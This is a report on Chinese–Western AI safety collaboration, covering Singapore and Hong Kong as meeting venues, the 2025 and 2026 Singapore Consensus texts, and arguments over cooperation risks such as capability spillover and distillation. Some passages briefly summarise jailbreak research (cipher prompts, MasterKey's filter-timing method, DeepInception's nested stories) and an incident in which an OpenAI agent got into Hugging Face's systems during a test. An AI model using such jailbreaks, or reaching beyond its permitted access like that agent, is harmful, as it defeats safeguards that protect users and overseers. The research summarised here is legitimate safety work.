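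Several people also took part in more than one dialogue or report. Yao signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice, according to the participant list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have all taken part in IDAIS, co-written the *Science* paper and worked on the International AI Safety Report, so these are not three fully separate Chinese–Western collaborations.

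The objection that signing carries little risk is weaker for the Chinese signatories. They signed alongside Americans while their government restricts some AI experts' travel, and this could become awkward for them if the political mood changes. But the Chinese government has itself called for international cooperation on AI safety, so signing is safer than it would be on most political subjects.

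A small group can also matter if its members have access to people in power. Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work training young scientists, and a month later the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. Some Western commentators saw a connection, although the letter was about education and many Chinese officials and advisers were working on AI rules at the time.

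Relying on a few famous people is also a practical weakness. Yao and Hinton are both in their late seventies, and few younger scientists have the standing to bring a former minister or a company founder to a meeting. The workshop behind the paper by Clymer and colleagues did include people earlier in their careers.

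## Meeting places: Singapore, Hong Kong and other third locations

Organisers of dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists often choose a third location, because a Chinese researcher may wait months for an American visa and an American university may discourage its staff from visiting Beijing. Both groups must be able to enter the location, local law must allow ordinary research discussion, and someone has to pay for the meeting. Neither government should regard the host as working for the other.

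| | Singapore | Hong Kong | Switzerland | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short visits by mainland Chinese citizens | No visa | Mainland travel permit with an endorsement | Visa | Visa |
| Short visits by American citizens | No visa | No visa | No visa | Online authorisation |
| Treated as China in US export rules | No | Yes | No | No |
| On OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists of supported places | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

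Some legal restrictions still apply when a meeting moves to a third location. An American needs a licence to show controlled source code to an employee of a listed Chinese institute, whether they meet in Singapore or California. Chinese experts who need permission to travel abroad also need it for Singapore.

### The 2025 Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, organised the meeting with support from the digital ministry, according to IMDA's *SCAI 2025*. With Singapore as host, the participants did not have to rely on Western donors or a Chinese state institute. Many researchers were already in the city that week for the ICLR conference.

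The resulting text, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), lists 113 people, 15 of them at mainland Chinese organisations such as Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The list includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but none from Chinese AI companies. One contributor was from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the United States had put on the Entity List a month earlier.

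A planning committee of eight wrote the first draft. Five worked at Western institutions, two at Tsinghua and one at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and on existing research agendas, many from Western organisations such as Anthropic and the UK institute. All participants received the draft, and the committee revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. Contributors took part as individuals, so the text doesn't commit their employers. It suggests that nobody objected strongly, but it is weaker evidence that everyone would have chosen the same priorities.

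The text divides technical safety research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** measures how likely and how severe a harm is. One open problem is how to let outsiders test a model without seeing its weights, while the developer doesn't learn which tests they run.
- **Development** covers specifying what a system should do, building it and verifying the result. For open-weight models, researchers need safeguards that survive tampering, since a few dozen steps of further training can often undo today's.
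- **Control** covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when it misbehaves. It includes off-switches, ways to trace harmful models, and methods for weaker overseers to supervise more capable systems.

### What rivals could share

Song and colleagues mark some topics as "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would benefit from sharing even with competitors. Their comparison is with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. The text gives these examples and says that there are others:

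- **Risk thresholds:** the points at which a model's abilities call for action, such as extra safeguards.
- **Dangerous abilities:** a warning that a new system could help criminals around the world. Methods for drawing out more of those abilities may be too sensitive to share.
- **Incidents:** records of serious failures, and shared systems for reporting them.
- **Risk management:** what has worked or failed in companies' safety frameworks.
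- **Verification:** some of the ways to check a developer's claims.

The limit on sharing information about dangerous abilities could make warnings hard to check. If a Shanghai laboratory warned a Californian one that a new model could help someone make a pathogen, but withheld the prompts that revealed this, the Californian laboratory would have to trust the warning or find the prompts itself.

Much of this reasoning comes from the study by Bucknall and colleagues, which the text cites. Two of its authors, Saad Siddiqui and Robert Trager, also contributed to the Consensus, so it isn't independent support for the study's conclusions.

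Participants could also agree on a research topic while their countries were in dispute over it. The 2025 text calls for better ways to prevent unwanted distillation, in which someone trains a model to imitate another model's outputs. Lim and Kok report that in September 2026 three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of such distillation. China called the accusation groundless.

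### The second meeting, in 2026

More than 100 people from 13 countries met again on 18 and 19 May 2026 and updated the text, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Chinese organisations played a larger part this time.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People named | 113 | About 120 |
| Of these, at mainland Chinese organisations | 15 | 22 |
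| Chinese-affiliated members of the leading committee | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
| Chinese-affiliated writing coordinators | 0 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |

Both Chinese-affiliated coordinators in 2026 worked for Concordia AI, and one was a lead writer. The arrival of companies matters more, because their staff can change how a model is built and tested. But only five of the 15 people from Chinese organisations in the 2025 text reappear in 2026, so although many people have met through the meetings, most have not had a second chance to talk there.

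The new text adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because incidents were increasing despite efforts to prevent them. This area includes monitoring how people use AI and responding to accidents. A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, including giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. For each principle, the report compares the rules in places including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union.

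Bengio and colleagues also changed the meaning of "mutual interest" from information worth sharing in 2025 to work on which developers can collaborate with little risk in 2026. Collaboration requires more from rivals than sharing information does, though the 2026 text makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

In the *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), Singapore's digital minister welcomed offers to fund research on the agreed priorities but named no donors or amounts. There is no public sign yet that this money has paid for a joint Chinese–Western experiment. Thirty-eight people had signed up for a smaller follow-up to the 2025 text, according to the event page for *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, from Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub.

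Singapore's politicians have since promoted some of the same ideas. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a United Nations treaty framework (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). Another minister, Tan Kiat How, saw common ground in evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). In October, the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, called for an international trial of incident reporting (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). The scientists had listed incident records as safe to share a year and a half earlier, so they may have influenced his proposal. But IMDA officials helped write the Consensus, so the government could also have influenced the scientists.

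### Singapore's conferences, tests and universities

Besides ICLR in 2025, Singapore hosted EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, in 2023, and AAAI, a large general AI conference, in January 2026. This was AAAI's first meeting outside North America. Chinese authors could attend ICLR and AAAI without a visa, unlike those who had trouble reaching Bremen for IJCAI.

Smaller meetings often take place around large ones. In December 2024, Concordia AI and the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore body that promotes AI testing, brought together more than 20 specialists for a closed-door discussion of common approaches to safety tests. The meeting took place alongside a governance forum, and aisafetychina's summary doesn't attribute comments to individuals.

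Singapore's government also works with each side through its own AI testing, mostly separately. Its AI Safety Institute, based at NTU, and South Korea's institute have tested whether AI agents leak data during routine work. Singapore AISI's web page *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which also lists the institute's other reports, describes a 2026 exercise in which people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data and found that protection was inconsistent and often inadequate across languages. An earlier regional exercise included experts from China, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an account by IMDA officials. These exercises test finished applications, so nobody has to reveal how a model was built.

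Singapore's main official project with China compares the two countries' rules. *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* (Yew, 2026) reports that IMDA and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology have finished mapping their AI governance frameworks onto each other. Singapore has also mapped its testing framework onto an American one. A company that has met a requirement in one country can use these mappings to find the corresponding requirement in the other. This may reduce repeated paperwork, but it doesn't require Chinese and American testers to work together.

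Singapore is trying to build an industry around such testing. In May 2026, it announced a scheme to accredit independent AI testers (AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026)). In June, IMDA agreed to work with Microsoft on the safety of advanced AI (CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026)). In July, the American safety group FAR.AI opened its first foreign office in Singapore, according to its press release, *FAR.AI 在新加坡设立首个国际办事处* (2026). Teo's speech presents safety as part of what Singapore offers investors, so the country has commercial as well as diplomatic reasons to be a good host.

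Universities allow much longer contact than conferences do. The 2026 Consensus lists 12 people from four Singapore universities, several of whom studied or worked abroad. Luke Ong of NTU spent decades at Oxford. Tan Zhi Xuan, who refused to review for NeurIPS, joined the National University of Singapore after a doctorate at MIT. Zhang Wenxuan earned a doctorate in Hong Kong and worked for Alibaba in Singapore before joining the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Nobody has published a count of Chinese-born and Western safety researchers at these universities, so it is unclear how mixed the departments are.

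### Hong Kong

Hong Kong's universities do technical safety research too. In 2023, researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, its Shenzhen campus and Tencent found that GPT-4 would answer harmful requests written in cipher. The 2025 Consensus is probably citing this work when it mentions a model that gave bomb-making instructions in response to Morse code. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) contributed to the *AI Alignment* survey led from Peking University.

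Hong Kong's links to the mainland are partly institutional. HKUST has a campus in Guangzhou, and since 2018 researchers in Hong Kong have been able to spend some mainland government research money in the city. Links to the West depend more on individuals. HKUST's provost, Guo Yike, studied at Tsinghua and then spent most of his career at Imperial College London. Yi Ma, another Tsinghua graduate, left Berkeley for the University of Hong Kong in 2023, though neither he nor Guo is mainly a safety researcher.

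The Hong Kong government has subsidised the recruitment of senior scientists from abroad since 2021. When the Trump administration tried to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students in May 2025, HKUST offered places to those affected. No figure has been published for how many AI safety researchers have moved from the United States to Hong Kong, so it is unclear whether the field has gained from these efforts.

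The city also hosts business events. *Bridging the divide* (Chik, 2026) describes AI developers and entrepreneurs who met there in July 2026 to discuss working across borders. One of them, Pak-Sun Ting, called scientific collaboration a "small undercurrent" against geopolitics. The meeting was about building companies and sharing knowledge, so it isn't evidence of exchange on AI safety.

#### Security law and export rules

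Hong Kong's 2020 national security law makes it a crime to unlawfully give foreigners state secrets or national-security intelligence. A 2024 local ordinance adds that state secrets can include scientific and technological information whose disclosure would endanger national security. As on the mainland, a paper that uses public models is very unlikely to count as either offence, but sending an unpublished list of Chinese models' weaknesses abroad would be riskier.

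No AI safety researcher is publicly known to have faced charges under these laws. The laws may still discourage people from moving to Hong Kong. More than 360 academics, 7.4% of the total, left its public universities in 2021/22, the highest rate since Britain handed the city back in 1997. The departures covered all subjects, and strict pandemic rules probably caused some of them.

In July 2020, an executive order ended most of Hong Kong's separate treatment under American law and stopped Fulbright exchanges with both Hong Kong and the mainland. That December, the Commerce Department removed Hong Kong as a separate destination in its export rules. A Hong Kong laboratory therefore faces the same American export controls as one in Shanghai, with the same exclusions for published work.

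Under Chinese data rules, however, Hong Kong counts as outside the mainland. If a Berkeley group and a Beijing group met in Hong Kong to study logs of real chatbot conversations on a rented cluster, the Beijing group would have to follow the rules on sending personal data out of the mainland, and the Berkeley group would have to follow American rules as if it were dealing with China. Meeting in Singapore would remove only the second requirement.

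### Geneva and Bletchley Park

Geneva hosted the unofficial 2023 talks between Chinese experts and staff of Western AI companies, and the government meeting of May 2024. Many UN bodies and professional mediators are based in the city, including the HD Centre, a mediation group on the 2026 Consensus list. Neither set of talks is known to have led to joint research.

Britain persuaded China to attend the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent came, as well as government officials. China signed the general declaration on the first day but, unlike Singapore, was not among the governments that agreed on the second day to work with companies on testing new models. Britain can be a third location for Americans and Chinese, but Chinese guests have less reason to see it as neutral because it is a Western AI power with its own testing institute.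 Some IDAIS meetings have also taken place in Europe.

### Do these places work as bridges?

*In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) describes Singapore as a neutral hub for AI safety. A neutral hub can be useful even if it connects few people who wouldn't otherwise meet or work together.

The participant lists give mixed evidence of new contact. Six of the eight people on the 2025 planning committee had already written the *Science* paper on extreme risks together, so for them the Singapore meeting continued an existing connection. The Chinese companies that joined in 2026 are better evidence. Neither list shows anyone with a Hong Kong university affiliation, which suggests that Hong Kong had little part in this exchange, though the organisers chose whom to invite.

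Joint papers are a stricter test, and two experiments from 2023 show that all three groups of researchers can end up on one title page:

- *MasterKey* came from NTU, with co-authors at a university in Wuhan, the University of New South Wales and Virginia Tech. The team timed chatbots' replies to work out how their safety filters operated, then trained a model to write jailbreaks. Its prompts succeeded about 22% of the time on average.
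- *DeepInception* came from Hong Kong Baptist University, with co-authors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Sydney. It got models to give harmful answers by asking for stories within stories.

The origins of these ties give weaker support to the idea that Singapore and Hong Kong act as a bridge. Singapore did create one link, since the co-author in New South Wales had earned a doctorate at NTU. But *DeepInception* had three senior authors who had all studied at the University of Technology Sydney. They probably met through Australia, and one of them later took a job in Hong Kong.

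Two papers are too few to show how often this happens. The studies of publication records found only tentative evidence that any country acts as a bridge in AI research, and they didn't look at safety separately. Someone could count the safety papers that have authors in Singapore, mainland China and the West, and check whether the Chinese and Western authors had written together before. If most had, researchers in Singapore would be joining existing partnerships rather than starting them.

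### Chips, pressure and the cost of travel

Singapore's openness also makes American officials suspicious. In early 2025 they were looking into whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries there. That February, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone to Malaysia and may have contained such chips. Nvidia attributed about 18% of its sales that financial year to Singapore but shipped less than 2% of them there. The gap mostly reflects where Nvidia bills its customers, so it doesn't prove smuggling.

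The American chip rules of November 2026 extend licensing to Singapore. The rules don't restrict workshops, but they could make Singapore less convenient for large joint tests.

China has also shown, in the case of Manus, that moving to Singapore doesn't put a company beyond its reach. Singapore itself worries about foreign influence. In 2017 it expelled Huang Jing, a Chinese-born American professor at the National University of Singapore, accusing him of working with a foreign government that it didn't name. Huang denied this. The case shows that an academic intermediary can come under suspicion even in a friendly host country.

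China and the United States both want partners in the region, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026). China has invited Singapore to join its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, while the United States leads a rival coalition called Pax Silica. In September 2026, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had no common position on either (CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026)), and Singapore was still considering China's invitation. Wong told reporters in November that some division might be unavoidable in sensitive, high-end technology, Yew reports. Advanced AI models are an obvious candidate for such division, so safety researchers may be affected sooner than people who work on self-driving taxis, for example. The title of a July briefing, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026),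 is less hopeful than Singapore's official statements.

Traveling to a third location also takes time. A Berkeley researcher spends about 17 hours flying to Singapore, so a two-day workshop takes up most of a week. Professors and company staff can often spare that time, but a doctoral student or a small nonprofit may not be able to. Participants also don't see each other's laboratories, so they share little of the know-how that people pick up by working side by side. A year at a Singapore university would give a researcher from Beijing and one from Berkeley time to share it.

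## Risk analyses: the arguments for and against working together

Some people think Chinese and Western researchers shouldn't work together on AI safety at all, because they fear that joint work would strengthen a rival's AI or reveal secrets. Supporters answer that a dangerous system could do harm in both China and the West, wherever it was built. Much of this debate is about government talks or arms-control treaties. Joint research involves different people and usually ends in a public paper, so an argument against a treaty may not apply to it.

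### Four risks and four areas of research

Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away anything sensitive about the weapons, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. To judge where AI safety research could work in a similar way, they name four risks:

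- **Advancing AI everywhere:** safety research may also make systems more capable, or suitable for more uses, whoever develops them.
- **Advancing the rival's AI:** one partner may gain more than the other from the results, or from the knowledge and equipment that the project gives it.
- **Exposing secrets:** to estimate how much damage AI hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to know its weak points.
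- **Giving an opening for sabotage:** a partner could hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse shared computers.

They then consider these risks in four areas. Verification means confirming claims about an AI system or the computing behind it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations test what models can do and how safely they behave.

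| Area | Advancing AI everywhere | Advancing the rival's AI | Exposing secrets | Sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

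Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. Verification confirms something a developer has already claimed, so the partners can limit it to facts they both already know. The Open Skies Treaty worked this way, letting countries fly over each other's territory but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols mostly write down existing knowledge, and drafting one doesn't require handling a model.

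Researchers can use shared computers to train a dangerous model as well as to test one. Evaluations often depend on techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and developers can use the same techniques to improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tests, and some developers have since built the instruction into their reasoning models.

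The difference between the easier and harder areas is small. No rating is higher than moderate, and evaluations are only half a step worse than verification on three risks and equal on sabotage. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, made without a scoring rule or data on past leaks. The researchers did not study the benefits of working together in each area, and they don't advise against working together in the two harder areas. All 22 authors worked at Western organisations, so Chinese researchers might rate the risks differently.

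### Two test cases

Suppose teams at Tsinghua and Oxford design a way to confirm how much computing power a company used to train a model. Their method wouldn't make any model stronger, which supports the low rating for verification. But if it relied on a device inside the chips, the teams might need details that chip makers keep secret. Each government might also suspect the other country's team of leaving a flaw that would let that country's companies fake compliance.

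Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find bugs. That should work well for software, but outsiders can't inspect a finished chip as easily. Sabotage is also a small worry while a method is only in a university paper, but becomes a serious one once governments rely on it in a treaty.

If the same teams wrote a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, their biologists would have to identify the steps at which amateurs usually fail, and that list could help an attacker. A developer who wanted a dangerous model could also use the test scores to measure progress. A rating of "moderate" seems, if anything, too low for this project.

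Yet the Virginia Tech and Renmin University experiment on persuading chatbots to break their rules was also an evaluation. The team tested public models and published its findings, so the partners had few secrets to expose. The risks vary more between individual evaluations than between the four areas, so the framework is more useful for checking a particular project than for approving or rejecting a whole field.

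### Where Chinese and American documents agree

A topic can be low-risk and still interest only one of the two countries. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, therefore looked for concerns that both share. Saad Siddiqui also co-led Bucknall's study, so the two analyses are not fully independent. The team worked in four steps:

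1. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. These included laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.
2. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and picked out 430 passages, 241 of them Chinese.
3. They labelled each passage by the risk or the method of governing AI that it discussed.
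4. Two researchers separately judged how far the two countries agreed on each topic, then discussed any differences until they reached a shared answer.

| Agreement | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
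| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot projects |

The study covers AI policy in general, and the strongest agreement it finds is on issues that makers of almost any product face. Agreement is only moderate on dangerous capabilities, the topic closest to AI safety. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a safety standard but removed the passage from a later draft. A Chinese state think tank tested models for advice on hazardous chemicals, but it classed such advice as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials were instead asking whether AI makes chemical and biological weapons easier to build than the internet already does. Two delegations could therefore agree to "test for chemical risks" and then build very different tests.

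The American half of the comparison is also dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, and the study relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which has since been rescinded. The researchers acknowledge this. They also didn't calculate how often their two judges agreed before discussion, so readers can't tell how much the ratings depend on who made them.

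Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss tests for capabilities that affect national security and ways to prevent criminals and terrorists from getting advanced AI. They would leave the reliability of commercial products to standards bodies. Bucknall puts evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation, but the two recommendations are compatible because officials can agree on which dangers to test for without sharing the tests.

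### Capability spillover

A capability spillover is an advance in what AI systems can do that results from research meant to make them safer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes several ways this can happen. Some methods improve both safety and capabilities from the start. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, whether the raters value free speech or the Communist Party's ideology. Developers can also repurpose a safety tool, such as by using a test of hacking skills to train a model to hack. And research on how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which particularly help developers who can't buy the best chips.

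RAND adds that a Chinese military with more controllable AI might use it in more weapons, just as good seatbelts and brakes may encourage people to drive faster. This objection would hold even if a safety method made AI no more capable. American officials similarly did not share permissive action links with Pakistan, partly because they feared that better control over its nuclear weapons would lead it to keep them at higher readiness.

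The usual reply is that China's skilled researchers will discover most of the same methods anyway. RAND accepts this but thinks even a few months' lead could matter if AI starts to improve much faster. It prefers cooperation on less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting, where China has practical experience that Americans could learn from.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, would judge each method by how much it improves safety compared with capability. If a method made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can yet measure safety that precisely. RLHF shows the difficulty, since it taught models to refuse dangerous requests but also made them much more useful as products. Sheehan also expects that some future safety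 breakthroughs may come from China, in which case a refusal to share would hurt the West too.

The objection is weaker for academic research, because the results are public anyway. As with the congressional reports on universities, critics would have to show that what the partners share beyond the paper would help a developer much.

### Can a Chinese partner be independent?

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, doubt that China cooperates in good faith. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), they recall a 2006 agreement that made a reactor by the American company Westinghouse central to China's nuclear energy programme. Over the next decade, organisations tied to the Chinese government stole technical data from Westinghouse, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. They say China has also passed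 stolen technology to its military, and the policy of military-civil fusion makes such transfers more likely.

Even a sincere Chinese scientist may have to share notes from a joint project with the state, because China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A Western university can look up a partner's employer, funders and earlier co-authors, but it can't find out whether a ministry has privately asked for the partner's notes.

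The Westinghouse case is a poor match for most safety research, because the company had valuable trade secrets, unlike a team surveying public papers. The partner's independence matters when a project involves private models, unreleased results or know-how. This is a good reason to limit access to those things, but a weaker reason to forbid all joint papers.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further. They expect China to sign AI agreements in order to break them while law-abiding American companies comply. Past arms-control treaties, in their view, limited what the United States could learn about the restricted types of weapon, while a country that ignored the rules learned more. They also consider verification nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon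 without any change that an inspector could see. They compare such agreements with Atoms for Peace, an American initiative of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology and sometimes helped countries build weapons. (They disclose that the AI model Claude wrote most of the passage containing the last two arguments.)

Their point about everyday use is strong. But much research on verification deals with training, which for the largest models requires many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Dodge and Hochberg want strict controls on those same chips, and governments can enforce them only if they can find out where the chips are. The argument also concerns treaties, whereas a joint study of whether inspectors could detect cheating would be useful even if it found that they could not.

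### Accusations of capability extraction

The American government says China is making "aggressive, malicious" attempts to copy what American models can do. Beijing answered that the United States wants to hold back Chinese firms and monopolise the industry, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report. The dispute is mainly about distillation, or training one model on another's answers.

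Tension between the US and China over AI grew after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as capable as the leading American ones. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recounts that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that holds the AI dialogue with Brookings. On the American side, Dodge and Hochberg write that DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained on the outputs of Western models, but they cite no source.

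Even if all the accusations are true, they don't show that joint safety research leaks capabilities. A company can distil a model through its own account with the model's owner, or through someone else's, without collaborating on research. The accusations are more relevant to joint testing before release, because an American developer would hesitate to show an unreleased model to a company it suspects of copying the previous one.

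They could also cause trouble for honest researchers. A safety team that sends a closed model 100,000 prompts and saves the answers collects the same kind of data as a distiller. If the Western members of a mixed team ran the prompts and sent all the answers to their colleagues in Beijing, the model's owner might object, whatever the purpose. The team could reduce the problem by sharing only the scores and a small sample of answers.

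### What the United States could learn from talks

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, has seen official talks fail. He writes that the American government sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva meeting to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He concludes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing regards safety talks as a way to get technology. He thinks China would be unlikely to keep an agreement and that nobody could verify one. He accepts that the two countries will eventually have to cooperate against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Until then, he favors narrow safety talks and tighter export controls.

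Jeannette Chu, another former official, handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She argues that talks are worthwhile even without an agreement because they show Washington where Chinese AI is going, what has worked and what has failed. She says a country that stays away can't understand the other's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

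Sheehan makes a gentler version of the argument. American officials can't take a Chinese promise on trust, but detailed questions often reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Without such contact, each government will assume that the other is ignoring safety to win, and may cut corners itself. In University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du add that the United States can benefit from narrow cooperation without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. For example, the United States has an interest in stopping an AI-driven cyber incident before it spreads through software that both countries use.

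However, Chinese officials can also learn about American AI from the talks. And if they read Chu's argument that the talks are valuable to Americans for finding weaknesses to exploit, they have a good reason to send diplomats instead of engineers.

### Chinese suspicion of safety talks

Many Chinese commentators suspect that Western concern about AI safety is partly a way to hold China back. Before the official talks resumed in September 2026, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to state television, warned that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) traces this fear to Washington's use of "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls. In a speech that July, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control and criticised countries that stretch the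 idea of national security too far.

An essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave the sceptics new arguments that September. He called for AI development to slow down for safety reasons and said this would require cooperation with China, but he also urged the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping its chip restrictions. ABC News reports that China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

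The Global Times exaggerated a real link between safety and containment. An Anthropic representative, Chhabra (2025), had told the US Senate that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI. A company that asks for Chinese cooperation on safety while lobbying against Chinese access to chips can easily look insincere from Beijing. Some Western specialists also object to Anthropic's position. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, the newsletter of *Promising Topics* co-author Jeffrey Ding, compares the company's writing on China to religious dogma.

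Chinese writers can point to restrictions on models as well as chips. In June 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, so it took the models offline worldwide, according to *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily. The article compares the demand to Cold War tactics. Suspicion has led to restrictions in China too. Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model, according to Xiao.

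The best reply is that China has its own reasons to care about safety. Thorbecke reports, using Concordia AI's figures, that monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% from June 2025 to April 2026. Chinese scientists would probably not do so much of this work if the risks were only an American pretext. Amodei's proposed slowdown would also apply to American companies, including his own. Chinese officials could test whether a safety proposal is honest by checking whether it restricts its author's country too.

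Sheehan and Thorbecke both want to keep safety separate from trade negotiations, so that neither government can offer safer AI in exchange for chips. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would also leave export controls off the agenda. This addresses the American fear that China will demand technology in return for safety. It does less to address the concerns of Chinese critics, because the chip controls they object to would stay in place during the talks.

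Xiao criticises both governments. She writes that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions, and that Beijing hasn't publicly said what it wants from the talks. She is also concerned that individual scientists have fewer chances to meet, and says they need places where they can disagree openly without worrying that attending will make future travel harder. To show why contact matters, she cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and people contained it with help from an open model from Zhipu. The incident shows that a Chinese model can be useful in an American emergency, but anyone can download that model, so it isn't evidence that researchers from the two countries worked together.

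### Questions that evidence could answer

Some of these disagreements are about facts. McGuire puts China eight months behind the United States in AI, while Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between their leading models at two to three months. Researchers could narrow this disagreement by choosing a set of tests and comparing when each country's best public model reached the same score, though this would leave out unreleased models.

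| Disputed question | Evidence that would help |
| --- | --- |
| Did Chinese companies distil American models? | Account records and logs from the American developers, checked by an outsider |
| Does joint safety research leak more than the published papers? | Security reviews of past projects, compared with what the teams published |
| Can inspectors verify limits on AI training? | Trials in which one team tries to cheat and another tries to catch it |
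| Does China use official talks mainly to ask for chips? | Delegation lists and agendas from Geneva and the 2026 talks |

Governments or companies hold most of this evidence and have reasons to keep it private. The verification trials are the exception, because universities could run them with ordinary computers and publish the results.

Better evidence wouldn't end the argument, because people draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. If China is only two months behind, a supporter of joint work can say that the United States has little lead to protect. McGuire would see more danger, because he thinks a smaller gap makes it easier for China to threaten the United States.

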